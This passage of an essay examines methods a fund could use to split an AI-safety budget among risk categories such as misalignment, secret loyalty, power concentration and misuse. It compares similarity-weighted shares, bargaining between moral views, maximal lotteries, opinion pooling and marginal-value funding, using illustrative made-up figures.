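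Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that this works with ordinary straight-line distance in any number of dimensions, but it can fail with other distances. If distance is measured in city blocks, the balls around two items can overlap a third item's ball by different amounts even when both items are equally far from it, which breaks symmetry. This matters to a fund because its staff can fill in a table of distances but have no map on which to draw the balls.

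### Working from a table of distances

A fund could use its table to group categories into clusters, putting any two that are closer than a chosen cutoff in the same cluster, and then split the money equally between clusters and within each one. But suppose the cutoff is 0.3 and all four categories start in separate clusters. If staff revised the distance between two of them from 0.31 to 0.29, the share of each would fall from 25 to 16.7 percent.

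Berriaud and colleagues avoid such jumps by averaging over all cutoffs up to a maximum, α. Their simplest version has four steps:

1. Pick a cutoff *r* and link every two categories whose distance is at most *r*.
2. Put two linked categories in the same class if they have links to exactly the same other categories.
3. Give each class an equal share and divide it equally among the categories in the class.
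4. Do this for every cutoff from 0 to α and average the results.

At any one cutoff,

share of a category = 1 / (number of classes × number of categories in its class).

The distances can come from any source, as long as the distance between two categories is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The simplest choice is to average evenly over the cutoffs, but the method also allows some cutoffs to count more than others.

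To apply this to AI risk, suppose the fund lists misalignment, secret loyalty, power concentration and misuse, and measures distance by remedy. A distance of 0 means that the same work would help equally with both risks, and 1 means that the overlap is too small to matter. These distances are made up, like the weights in the earlier example:

| | Secret loyalty | Power concentration | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
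| Misalignment | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Secret loyalty | | 0.5 | 1 |
| Power concentration | | | 1 |

Two points support placing secret loyalty near misalignment here. Forethought sees a lot of overlap between the measures against AI-enabled coups and those against AI takeover, including alignment audits, monitoring, and security against insiders who tamper with training. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to address loyalties that a company declares openly, but that secret ones need technical solutions.

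With α set to 1, the links change at cutoffs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The table gives each category's share, in percent:

| Cutoff | Classes | Misalignment | Secret loyalty | Power concentration | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | All four separate | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Misalignment with secret loyalty | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | All four separate | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
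| 0.6 to 1 | All except misuse together | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50.0 |
| Average | | 19.2 | 19.2 | 24.2 | 37.5 |

The average weights each row by the length of its range, so misuse gets 0.2 × 25 + 0.3 × 33.3 + 0.1 × 25 + 0.4 × 50 = 37.5 percent.

The row from 0.5 to 0.6 looks odd because all four categories count as separate again. At those cutoffs, secret loyalty is linked to both misalignment and power concentration, which are not linked to each other, so no two categories have the same links.

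This method can increase a category's share of the budget when staff judge it to be more like another category, which should not happen. If staff decide that secret loyalty is closer to power concentration than they thought, and lower the distance between them from 0.5 to 0.4, secret loyalty's share rises from 19.2 to 20 percent.

### Adding a near-copy

We now add rogue AI, which is 0.05 from misalignment and as far from each of the other categories as misalignment is. The last column shows the limit the shares approach if someone keeps adding such copies, each 0.05 from misalignment and from every other copy.

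| Share of the budget (%) | Four categories | One near-copy added | Any number of near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment and its copies | 19.2 | 24.9 | 41.3 |
| Secret loyalty | 19.2 | 15.6 | 6.3 |
| Power concentration | 24.2 | 22.3 | 16.3 |
| Misuse | 37.5 | 37.3 | 36.3 |

Misuse, which is far from misalignment, loses only a quarter of a percentage point when the first copy is added, compared with 5 points under an equal split. However many copies are added, it never loses much more than one point, while under an equal split the copies would eventually receive almost the whole budget.

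The categories most similar to the new one lose share instead. At any cutoff that puts secret loyalty in the same class as misalignment, the members split the class's share equally, so adding a member leaves less for secret loyalty. Adding an exact duplicate of misalignment would still reduce secret loyalty's share by 3.3 points and power concentration's by 1.7. The method's results therefore still depend on how risks are divided into categories. A program officer responsible for misalignment could more than double its share by listing variants of it, and most of the increase would come from the colleagues whose work is most similar.

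The fund could at least publish a table alongside its budget showing how much each category would lose if somebody added an exact copy of another. Berriaud and colleagues define a coefficient for this kind of loss because they want platforms to be able to explain to someone why a post has lost weight. Their definition covers a single cutoff and leaves the averaged version to future work, but the losses of 3.3, 1.7 and 0 points are the same calculation applied to the averages.

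The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the result for misuse. With these settings, adding a copy of misalignment can change the share of a category at least 1 away by at most 2 × the number of categories × the distance of the copy, which is 2 × 4 × 0.05 = 0.4, or 40 percentage points. A fund with a short list should calculate the actual effect instead of relying on the bound.

### Different does not mean important

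Misuse gets the largest share only because it is unlike the other three categories. If someone added AI-written junk mail as a new category, at a distance of 1 from every other category, it would get $26.8 million of a $100 million budget. That is as much as misuse would then get and nearly twice as much as misalignment.

Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge that their weights deal only with redundancy, and they expect a separate step to assess quality and relevance. A fund would need a similar step to keep trivial risks off the list, which would require the judgments of importance that it hoped to avoid.

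The method can also reduce the weight of genuine agreement. In a toy experiment, Berriaud and colleagues took a feed of 26 posts, including six similar posts from independent users, and had an attacker add 20 variants of another post. With equal weights, the attacker's campaign took up close to half of the feed. Their method cut its share to about that of a few independent posts, but the six independent users also lost weight, because the distances between posts didn't show whether agreement was real or manufactured. Similarly, if several research teams separately concluded that misalignment was a large danger and each proposed a budget line for a different form of it, the fund would give those lines less weight, as if they had been added to inflate the category's share.

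### Choosing what makes two risks alike

The distances above measure overlap in remedies, but staff could measure similarity by actor or by outcome instead. That choice affects which categories secret loyalty resembles, so it reopens the dispute over where secret loyalty belongs.

If we compare categories by actor, secret loyalty and power concentration are almost the same, since both involve people seeking power for themselves, so we set the distance between them at 0.1. Misuse also involves people who intend harm, though usually different people, so we set it at 0.6 from both. We set misalignment at a distance of 1 from the other three because no person intends the harm.

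When the categories are compared by outcome, secret loyalty and power concentration are again at a distance of 0.1 from each other. Both are at a distance of 0.5 from misalignment, since in all three cases most people permanently lose control over their future. Misuse, which ends in mass death, is at a distance of 1 from the other three.

| Share of the budget (%) | By remedy | By actor | By outcome |
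|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 19.2 | 39.2 | 24.2 |
| Secret loyalty | 19.2 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Power concentration | 24.2 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Misuse | 37.5 | 25.8 | 40.8 |

The misalignment budget doubles between the first column and the second, an increase of $20 million. By comparison, the budget for work on takeover varied by $14.3 million between carvings A, B and C under the equal split. The budget for secret loyalty, the category that people disagree about, hardly changes. Most of the change is in misalignment and misuse, whose budgets rise or fall depending on how different they seem from the other categories.

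Remedy is the easiest of the three measures for a fund to defend, because two budget lines that would pay for the same work are redundant. But people can disagree about remedies too. A commenter on Forethought's report described, without endorsing, a "cynical world" in which leaders guard against a coup by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. Those appointments would do nothing about misaligned AI, so the distance between the two risks would be much larger than if the main remedy were an audit.

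The shares also depend on α, which Berriaud and colleagues let the user choose. Averaging the remedy distances over cutoffs up to 0.5 instead of 1 would lower misuse's share of the budget from 37.5 to 30 percent and raise power concentration's from 24.2 to 30 percent.

Software can calculate the distances between categories from their written descriptions, but someone has to choose the measure. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) compares the 15 categories in a taxonomy of workplace AI risks. Their average similarity, on a scale where 1 is the most similar, was 0.01 when measured by vocabulary and 0.24 when measured by a language model's representation of meaning. "Skill erosion" and "deskilling", for example, are different words for much the same thing. Program officers who write their own descriptions could also make a category look more distinctive by rewording it.

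If the fund asks people for distances, their answers might depend on what else is on the list, as their weights often do. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that they would. In one of his experiments, people chose which of three faces most resembled a neutral one. They picked the frowning face more often when the other two were smiling than when one of the others was also frowning. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated his work and found an average effect of 4.75 percent. A simpler explanation is that people who think a neutral face looks like a smile split their choices when there are two smiling faces. When Evers and Lakens had participants rank all the faces, which removes this problem, their combined data showed no effect.

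This is mildly encouraging for a fund, although judging faces is much easier than judging AI risks. The fund should ask people to rank the categories by similarity or to score each pair. If it asks only which category is most like secret loyalty, adding rogue AI to the list could lead some people to choose it instead of misalignment, which could make power concentration look like the closest match.

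### Whether a graded judgment does less damage

A defender of the method could reply that staff are better off arguing over distances than over boundaries, because they can compromise on a distance. The arithmetic supports this for the dispute over secret loyalty. Suppose some staff accept the remedy table, while others would swap two entries, putting secret loyalty 0.2 from power concentration and 0.5 from misalignment. The swap raises misalignment's share from 19.2 to 24.2 percent, a difference of 5 points. With three clusters, misalignment gets 16.7 percent if it shares a cluster with secret loyalty and 33.3 percent if it doesn't, a difference more than three times as large. Smaller disagreements over distance have even less effect. For example, raising the distance between misalignment and secret loyalty from 0.2 to 0.3 changes every share by less than a point.

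Giving similar categories a shared weight works only when staff agree on what kind of similarity to measure. Someone who sorts risks by actor and someone who sorts them by remedy disagree about most of the distances in the table, and their budgets for misalignment are 20 points apart. They could average their distances, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give each measure, as they would if they divided the budget using several measures of harm.

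## Dividing money between rival views of the risks

When staff disagree about which dangers matter, a fund can divide its money between their views instead of between the risks. Some staff might think AI takeover is the main danger and want to spend nearly everything on preventing it, while others might worry most about power grabs. Staff can divide the money this way without agreeing on a set of categories or on what makes two risks similar. But the fund then needs a list of views, and someone can split or merge the views on that list too. The amounts may also change if the fund adds variants of a project to the options, or negotiates each budget line separately instead of settling them all at once.

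Most of the theory comes from philosophers who ask how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. Disagreement about AI risk is partly factual, and the standard way to handle factual uncertainty is to maximize expected value. But Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) point out in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that the worldviews philanthropists use combine moral and factual positions. So methods designed for moral theories are a reasonable place to start, though they may not fit perfectly.

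### Following the most credible view

Suppose the fund has 60 percent credence (degree of belief) in the takeover view and 40 percent in the power-grab view. The simplest rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to follow the view with the highest credence, so the whole $100 million goes to preventing takeover. Now suppose the takeover view is split into two versions, one expecting a sudden takeover and the other a slow one, and the fund has 30 percent credence in each. The power-grab view then has the highest credence of the three, so all the money goes to work on power grabs, even though the fund's total credence in takeover is still 60 percent.

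*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) discusses a reply that Gustafsson and Torpman gave in 2014, which was to count two theories as one only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they disagree. The sudden and slow versions would probably fail this test, since people who expect a sudden takeover might pay for emergency measures that the others would consider premature. The fund would then have to count three views and follow the one with 40 percent. The test removes the ambiguity, but it penalizes a view whose supporters have worked out their differences in detail.

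The philosopher William MacAskill objected with a similar case. Someone is almost certain that benefits to worse-off people matter more than benefits to others, but is unsure how much more. She divides her credence among many versions of this theory and finds each less credible than utilitarianism, which counts equal benefits equally. Even if all the versions recommend the same act, she has to follow utilitarianism.

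Gustafsson replied that anyone who thinks the versions belong together must have a better way of grouping theories, and could use that instead. If the critic merely thinks we should do whatever is most likely to be right, he said, that rule can lead to cyclical choices. He added that a theory with an arbitrary detail, such as an exact extra weight for the worse off, may deserve to be at a disadvantage. These replies don't help the fund much, because its staff have no agreed grouping to use instead, and the speed of a takeover is an unknown fact rather than an arbitrary detail.

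Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, proposed a coarser version. It groups theories whose values can be compared, then follows the group with the most credence. If both takeover views measure success in lives saved, they form one group with 60 percent credence, and splitting them doesn't change the result. But people worried about power grabs may also be counting lives. All three views would then form one group, and the rule would maximize expected value. The power-grab view stays separate only if it involves a value, such as political freedom, that nobody can convert into lives.

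Gustafsson later raised a different problem for My Favourite Theory. Suppose the fund has 50 percent credence in each of two views and is waiting for a study that will raise one of them to 60 percent. After the study, it can choose a specialized program, worth 5 according to the view that the study supported and 1 according to the other, or a shared program, worth 4 according to both. My Favourite Theory always picks the specialized program. If a view is true, there is a 60 percent chance that the study will support it, so the expected value of this policy is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 whichever view is true. Always choosing the shared program is worth 4. Following My Favourite Theory is therefore worse by the standards of both views, and Gustafsson concluded that we should reject it.

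### Shares in proportion to credence

Kaczmarek and colleagues start from a principle they call Proportionality, under which someone with *x* percent credence in a theory spends *x* percent of their resources as that theory recommends. They suggest that the donors behind Open Philanthropy do something like this, although the funder says it follows no precise formula.

Under Proportionality, the split that reversed the result of My Favourite Theory doesn't change how much money goes to each side. People who hold the power-grab view still direct $40 million, and the other $60 million becomes two portions of $30 million, one for each version of the takeover view. The two versions may recommend different projects, but that reflects a real difference between them. The takeover total stays the same because credences in mutually exclusive views add up, just as scenario weights do under proportional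 shares.

Maximizing expected value passes the same test, but usually doesn't divide the money. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor with 60 percent credence in a theory on which deworming does five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40 percent in a theory on which the ratio is reversed. If the less effective charity scores 1 per dollar on each theory, the expected score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 for deworming and 2.6 for soup kitchens. Unless returns diminish, all the money goes to deworming. The calculation also requires a common scale for the two theories, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists.

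Proportionality can waste money, though, because the views may fund work that opposes each other's. In another of the paper's examples, a donor has equal credence in a theory that favors creating more happy people and a theory that opposes creating anyone. She could give half her money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, but the effects would cancel out. Malaria nets do some good on either theory, so giving everything to malaria nets would be better on both than the proportional split.

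### Bargaining between views

Kaczmarek and colleagues solve this problem by imagining a representative for each theory who controls a proportional share of the money and can make deals with the others. They predict the deal using a solution that John Nash proposed in 1950. Each party's *disagreement point* is what it gets if the talks fail. The Nash solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains above these points.

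Only each side's own comparisons between outcomes affect the result. If one representative insists that everything at stake in her view is ten times as important as the others think, all her gains are multiplied by ten, and so are all the products. The same outcome still has the largest product, so she gains nothing by exaggerating in this way. If the budget were instead divided among risks in proportion to their weights, a program officer could gain by inflating a weight.

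Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, studied a version that raises each gain to the power of the fund's credence in the view. With two views, the fund maximizes

(gain of the first)^(credence in the first) × (gain of the second)^(credence in the second).

They noted that identical copies of a view do not affect this version. If *g* is the gain to a view with 60 percent credence, splitting the view into two identical halves replaces *g*^0.6 with *g*^0.3 × *g*^0.3, which is the same number.

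Without the exponents, the division depends on how many representatives each side has. Suppose each side values only its own projects and would get nothing if the talks failed. If takeover work gets a fraction *x* of the budget, one representative from each side would maximize *x*(1 − *x*) and agree on $50 million each. If the takeover side sends two representatives, they maximize *x*²(1 − *x*), and takeover work gets $66.7 million. The weighted version gives takeover work $60 million in both cases.

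Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted solution, but with the proportional split as the disagreement point. They consider the difference from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version unimportant for their purposes. The choice of version has no effect when no deal is possible, since the shares remain proportional, but it does affect the shares when the parties can gain from a deal.

To see how, suppose the fund can also pay for audits of AI models, and each side thinks that a dollar spent on audits does 70 percent as much good as a dollar spent on its own favorite work. Neither side sees any value in the other's favorite. Without a deal, takeover work gets $60 million and power-grab work gets $40 million. If the whole budget went to audits, each side would regard it as equal to $70 million for its own favorite, so both would gain. The takeover side would gain only 10, however, compared with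 30 for the other side, so it can hold out for some money of its own. The Nash solution gives these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Bargain | Audits | Takeover work | Power-grab work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Unweighted, one representative per view | 95.2 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Unweighted, takeover view split in two | 82.5 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Weighted by credence, split or not | 87.6 | 12.4 | 0 |

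Takeover work gets more than three times as much money when its supporters send a second representative to the unweighted talks. Economists call a related effect the Harsanyi paradox. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, explains that people who bargain as a single unit can do worse than they would separately, because their several rights to make proposals become one. He removes this disadvantage in his main example by making a coalition's chance of having its proposal chosen proportional to its size. Credence exponents similarly give each view bargaining weight in proportion to its credence.

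The audit example also shows that spending can end up far from the proportional shares even when every view starts with its fair portion. Under the example's assumptions, the two sides can make a deal whenever each thinks the shared project is more than half as good per dollar as its own favorite.

People who disagree about timing can also trade. Those who expect a sudden takeover within a few years might borrow money now from those who worry about gradual disempowerment, and repay it later. The two groups could also bet on how quickly AI will advance, with the loser giving up part of a future budget. Someone must enforce these deals, because the borrowers may feel that a new emergency matters more than repaying the loan. The fund's credences may also have changed by the time the loan is due, leaving the borrowers with less money to repay it.

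### Negotiating each budget line separately

Credence exponents protect the result against one way of changing the count, but it still depends on how many decisions the parties negotiate together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with an agent called Jenny who faces two unrelated choices. She must kill one person or let two die, and give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping local homeless people.

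Jenny has equal credence in two theories. On the utilitarian theory, it is slightly better to kill one person than to let two die, and much better to reduce the risk of extinction than to help the homeless. On the commonsense theory, it is slightly better to help the homeless, but much worse to kill. In each cell, the first number is the value on the utilitarian theory and the second is the value on the commonsense theory:

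| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Suppose Jenny decides on the donation separately, and let *p* be the probability that she gives to extinction risk. Compared with the worst result for each theory, the utilitarian gain is 19*p* and the commonsense gain is 1 − *p*. The product, 19*p*(1 − *p*), is largest when *p* is one half, and this would still be true if the 19 were a million. The same reasoning applies to the killing, so she should toss a coin for each choice. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected value is 0 on both theories.

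If Jenny considers both choices together, she can reduce extinction risk and let two die, which is worth 9 on both theories. With a disagreement point of −10 for each theory, this option gives each a gain of 19, and the product of the gains is 361. No other option or mixture of options has as high a product. If she treats the choices separately, she gives up an outcome that is far better than two coin tosses on both theories.

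A fund's budget lines can take the place of Jenny's two choices. Suppose a fund has a $50 million misalignment line and a $50 million misuse line, and gives equal credence to two views that disagree about which projects to support with each. Supporters of one view have 19 points at stake in the misalignment line and 1 in the misuse line, and supporters of the other have the reverse. If the two sides negotiate the lines separately, they split each in half, and both sides get 10 of their 20 points. If they negotiate the lines together, each side decides how to spend the line it cares about more and gets 19. Merging the two lines into one category could therefore change every grant, even though the projects, views and credences stay the same.

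Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious problem. In principle, a person should bargain over every decision they will ever make, but nobody can do that, and any smaller set of decisions seems arbitrary. Maximizing expected value avoids this problem as long as the theories agree that the choices are separable. Partly for this reason, they tentatively judge bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected value maximization, though they say the matter is not clear-cut.

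Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the set of decisions need not be arbitrary. They suggest that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Nobody can plan a whole lifetime at once, but almost anyone could settle Jenny's two choices together, so she should reduce extinction risk and let two die.

On this view, a foundation whose board approves the whole annual budget would bargain over all of it. This is good practical advice because it lets people find trades across budget lines. But the result still depends on how the funder is organized. A fund that approves grants monthly can make different trades from one that approves them annually, unless the monthly fund's board can commit to later decisions.

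### Variants of a project on the ballot

A fund can avoid bargaining by asking its advisers to rank the projects and calculating the budget from their rankings. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, studied rules that turn rankings into a lottery over the options. They noted that the probabilities can also represent shares of a budget, and that their conditions are just as natural under that interpretation.

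If every adviser ranks a fast-takeover project and a slow-takeover project next to each other, in either order, the two projects are *clones*. A rule is *cloning-consistent* if adding or removing clones of one project doesn't change the shares of the other projects. A rule that gives every project an equal share is not cloning-consistent.

*Composition-consistency* adds a requirement about the clones themselves. The rule must divide their combined share in the proportions it would use if they were the only projects on the list. Suppose six advisers submit these rankings:

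| Number of advisers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Power grabs | Slow takeover | Fast takeover |
| 1 | Power grabs | Fast takeover | Slow takeover |
| 3 | Fast takeover | Slow takeover | Power grabs |

A simple rule lets each adviser assign a sixth of the budget to their first choice. Under this rule, power grabs and fast takeover get $50 million each, and slow takeover gets nothing. Power grabs would also get $50 million if the list had only one takeover project, so the rule is cloning-consistent. But if the two takeover projects were the only options, four advisers would choose the fast one and two the slow one. Composition-consistency therefore requires $33.3 million for fast takeover and $16.7 million for slow takeover. The rule fails this condition because it doesn't count how the three advisers who put power grabs first rank the takeover projects.

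*Population-consistency* means that if two separate panels of advisers would each choose the same division of the money, the combined panel must be able to choose it too. The simple rule satisfies this condition, but Brandl and colleagues proved that only one rule, *maximal lotteries*, satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. It compares two budgets by drawing one dollar at random from each and looking at the projects those dollars fund. The margin is the number of advisers who prefer the first project minus the number who prefer the second. A budget is maximal if its margin, averaged over all possible draws, is not negative against any other budget.

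Here is an example with nine advisers and three projects:

| Number of advisers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Takeover | Power grabs | Misuse |
| 3 | Power grabs | Misuse | Takeover |
| 2 | Misuse | Takeover | Power grabs |

Takeover beats power grabs by 6 votes to 3, power grabs beat misuse by 7 to 2, and misuse beats takeover by 5 to 4, so the margins are 3, 5 and 1. Because these results form a cycle, each project's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. Takeover gets 5/9 of the budget, or $55.6 million, misuse gets $33.3 million and power grabs get $11.1 million. The average margin against each project, weighted by these shares, is 0. Against takeover, for instance, it is (3/9) × 1 − (1/9) × 3 = 0.

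If takeover is split into two clones, fast and slow, and five advisers prefer the fast version, the amounts for misuse and power grabs don't change. The fast project gets all of takeover's $55.6 million, because the rule gives everything to the majority's choice when there are only two options.

This rule would be hard to defend to a board. Power grabs get the least money, although seven of the nine advisers prefer that project to misuse, which gets three times as much. The result can also change abruptly. If one of the three advisers in the middle row swaps her second and third choices, takeover beats misuse by 5 to 4, so it now beats both rivals and receives the entire $100 million. The simple rule would still divide the money 4 to 3 to 2 after the swap.

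Majority winners like this are common. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters, based on a standard model of political preferences. One option beat all the others in 98 percent of the simulations with three options and 59 percent of those with 50. A fund that adopted maximal lotteries to diversify might therefore rarely do so.

The original theorem described a panel only by the fraction of its members with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extended it to panels with a definite number of voters, as a fund's panel would have, and weakened one of its technical assumptions. The paper also showed that maximal lotteries are the only rule satisfying both conditions only when the supply of possible options is unlimited. If all options must come from a fixed list of five or more, other rules also satisfy both conditions, but they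 stay close to maximal lotteries. A fund that expects people to keep inventing new categories is closer to the unlimited case.

The protection against clones also requires every adviser to rank the variants next to each other. If one adviser puts power grabs between fast and slow takeover, the two are no longer clones, and splitting takeover may change the other shares. Specialists who think the speed of a takeover matters might well rank the projects this way.

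### Averaging what advisers think

When advisers provide probabilities instead of rankings, the fund has to combine them, and the method it uses determines whether merging categories can change the result. The usual method is *linear pooling*, a weighted average in which each adviser's weight is the same for every category. McConway showed in 1981 that this is the method that gives the same answer whether the fund merges categories before or after combining the advisers' probabilities.

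*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2013) states the classic result as two conditions. The fund must combine the probabilities for each event separately, and an event that every adviser considers certain must remain certain. The first condition prevents whoever draws up the list from changing the probability of one event by adding or removing others.

The main alternative, *logarithmic pooling*, multiplies the advisers' probabilities instead of adding them. With two equally weighted advisers, it takes the square root of each product and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the first adviser gives takeover 10 percent, secret loyalty 40 percent and everything else 50 percent, while the second gives 40, 10 and 50. Logarithmic pooling gives takeover and secret loyalty 22.2 percent each, or 44.4 percent together. If the fund merges the two categories before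 pooling, both advisers give the merged category 50 percent, and so does the pool. On a $100 million budget divided by probability, merging would add $5.6 million to the money for these two risks. The ordinary average gives the pair 50 percent whether or not they are merged.

When new evidence arrives, averaging can give different results depending on whether the fund averages the advisers' probabilities before or after updating them. Suppose one adviser gives 80 percent to the claim that misalignment is the main danger and another gives 20 percent. A new result is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the fund averages first, it starts at 50 percent and moves to 80 percent. If each adviser updates first, they reach 94 and 50 percent, which average to 72 percent. Logarithmic pooling gives 80 percent in either order. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for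 Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can be consistent under both merging categories and new evidence, except copying a single adviser.

The fund can remove this discrepancy by adjusting the advisers' weights as well as their probabilities. The first adviser considered the result about twice as likely (3.4/1.6) as the second did, so the weights should move from 50–50 to 68–32. With those weights, the average of 94 and 50 percent is 80 percent. This takes extra work, but it lets the fund keep a method that makes mergers harmless.

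Some researchers doubt that combined opinions should stay the same when categories are merged. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a man who asks two professors whether former president Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California. Their fuller answers also cover whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial, and they show that one professor deserves no weight. If the man sees only the merged probabilities for the two states, he can't discover this. A fund can guard against the problem by collecting weights for detailed scenarios, deciding how far to trust each adviser, and only then adding up the categories.

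Dietrich and List also find it implausible to set the probability of an artificial combination, such as "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase", without considering what people think about blizzards and interest rates separately. Broad headings such as "systemic risks" may be artificial combinations too, which is another reason to ask about their parts.

Averaging also works for advisers who submit whole budgets. Wagner (2009), in *Allocation Aggregation for a Finite Valuation Domain*, cites his earlier result with Lehrer that weighted averaging is the only method of combining fixed-total allocations that satisfies two similar conditions. He then shows that if the amounts must come from a finite set, such as whole percentages, the only method left is to copy one person's allocation. The fund can ask advisers for whole percentages but allow fractions in the averages.

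If the fund weights the advisers by its credence in their views, averaging their budgets gives the same result as letting each adviser spend a proportional share, so it misses the same deals. In the audit example, one adviser would put all $100 million into takeover work and the other would put it all into power-grab work. The weighted average gives $60 million to takeover work, $40 million to power-grab work, and nothing to the audits that both advisers would prefer to that split. To find such a deal, the fund would have to show the advisers the averaged budget and ask whether they could all agree on a better one.

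## Funding projects by their marginal value

A fund can also ignore categories and evaluate each project directly. Staff estimate a project's *marginal value*, the good that the next dollar would do, at every level of funding the project might reach. They then give each successive dollar to the project where it would do the most good, until the budget is spent. Unlike proportional shares, this method stops funding a risk when its worthwhile projects run out.

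Suppose the $100 million fund considers five projects and allocates money in steps of $10 million. The made-up numbers below show how much good each step would do.

| Project | First $10m | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of AI models | 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Research on controlling untrusted AI | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Safeguards against AI-designed pathogens | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Outside oversight of AI companies | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
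| Measuring how much influence humans retain | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Funding the ten best steps gives audits and control research $30 million each, safeguards $20 million, and the other two projects $10 million each. The worst step the fund pays for is worth 5 and the best one it turns down is worth 4, so no swap would increase the total value. This holds if a project's marginal value never rises as it gets more money and doesn't depend on what else the fund supports.

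The calculation uses only the budget and the numbers in the table. If staff moved audits from misalignment to power concentration, or removed both headings, each project would get the same amount as before.

The method also handles projects that help against several risks. Suppose half the value of the audits comes from preventing takeover and half from exposing secret loyalties. Under carving B, those scenarios belong to different program officers, so each officer values the first $10 million of audits at only 5. If the misalignment officer has $20 million, all of it goes to control research, whose two steps are worth 9 and 7. If the power concentration officer has $10 million, it goes to outside oversight, which is worth 7. Neither officer pays for audits, although the first $10 million of audits would do more good than any other step in the table. Under carving A, one officer is responsible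 for both scenarios and would fund audits first. A fund that values projects directly adds the two halves and enters the audits once, with a value of 10, so it doesn't have to decide which risk they belong to.

### How categories return through assumed returns

Few funds could fill in such a table for a whole field. A fund that has only weights might instead assume a curve for how quickly returns diminish in each category. If a category has weight *w* and receives *x* dollars, a common choice is

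good done = *w* × *x*^(1 − η) / (1 − η).

Returns diminish faster when η (eta) is higher. The marginal value is *w* / *x*^η. When η is 1, the formula for total value would divide by zero, so *w* × ln *x* replaces it, with a marginal value of *w* / *x*. When η is 2, total value is −*w* / *x*, which describes a harm that halves whenever spending doubles.

At the best division of the budget, the last dollar does equally good work in every category, because otherwise the fund could gain by moving a dollar. Setting *w* / *x*^η equal across categories gives

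share of a category ∝ *w*^(1/η).

The shares are proportional to the square roots of the weights when η is 2, and to their squares when η is 1/2. Shares stay the same when staff merge or split categories only if they are proportional to the weights themselves, which requires η to be 1. Returns are then logarithmic, so each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good.

Karnofsky roughly estimated that ten times the money within a cause would accomplish twice as much. On this curve, ten times the money does 10^(1 − η) times as much good, so his estimate implies that η is about 0.699. A fund that used this value would divide its money in proportion to *w*^1.43, which favors large categories, including ones that are large only because someone merged smaller ones.

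The mistake is to assume that a merged category has the same kind of curve as its parts, with a weight equal to their sum. To find the right curve, ask how much money each part would absorb before its marginal value fell to some level λ. For a part with weight *w*, the answer is (*w* / λ)^(1/η). The merged category should absorb the total of these amounts at every λ, so its weight must be

*W* = (Σ *w*^(1/η))^η.

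With η at 2, misalignment under carving A should have a weight of (√40 + √15 + √15)², or 198, instead of 70, because the category contains three separate lines of work. If the category receives $30 million, each line gets only part of it, so the next dollar funds better opportunities than it would in a single line that had already received $30 million.

The table shows how much takeover receives, in millions of dollars. The fund uses the same η between and within categories.

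| η | A, weights added | B, weights added | C, weights added | Any carving, correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.699 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 23.5 | 36.9 | 32.2 | 29.1 |

With the correct weights and η at 2, takeover gets $29.1 million under all three carvings, the same as when the fund applies the square-root formula directly to the scenarios. The correction makes the division the same under every carving for any η. But the fund needs to know the weights of the individual scenarios to use it, and with those weights it could divide the budget among the scenarios without using categories.

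Even with the correct formula, splitting takeover into equal fast and slow versions raises its total from $29.1 million to $36.8 million when η is 2. Whether that increase is a mistake depends on the projects. If the same researchers would do the same experiments to prevent either version, money spent on one also uses up the opportunities in the other, so there is only one curve and $29.1 million is right. If a fast takeover calls for emergency shutdown plans and a slow one for new laws, a dollar spent on plans leaves the opportunities in law untouched, and $36.8 million is right. Staff could check how many of the best proposals for preventing one version are also among the best for preventing the other.

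Even with logarithmic returns, a fund can misallocate its budget if it ignores what others spend. Suppose η is 1 and other funders already spend $200 million on takeover and nothing on the other four scenarios. The fund's $100 million brings the total to $300 million, and takeover's proportional share of that is $120 million. Takeover already receives more than this, so the fund should give it nothing and divide its own money among the other four scenarios by weight. Secret loyalty and gradual disempowerment then get $25 million each.

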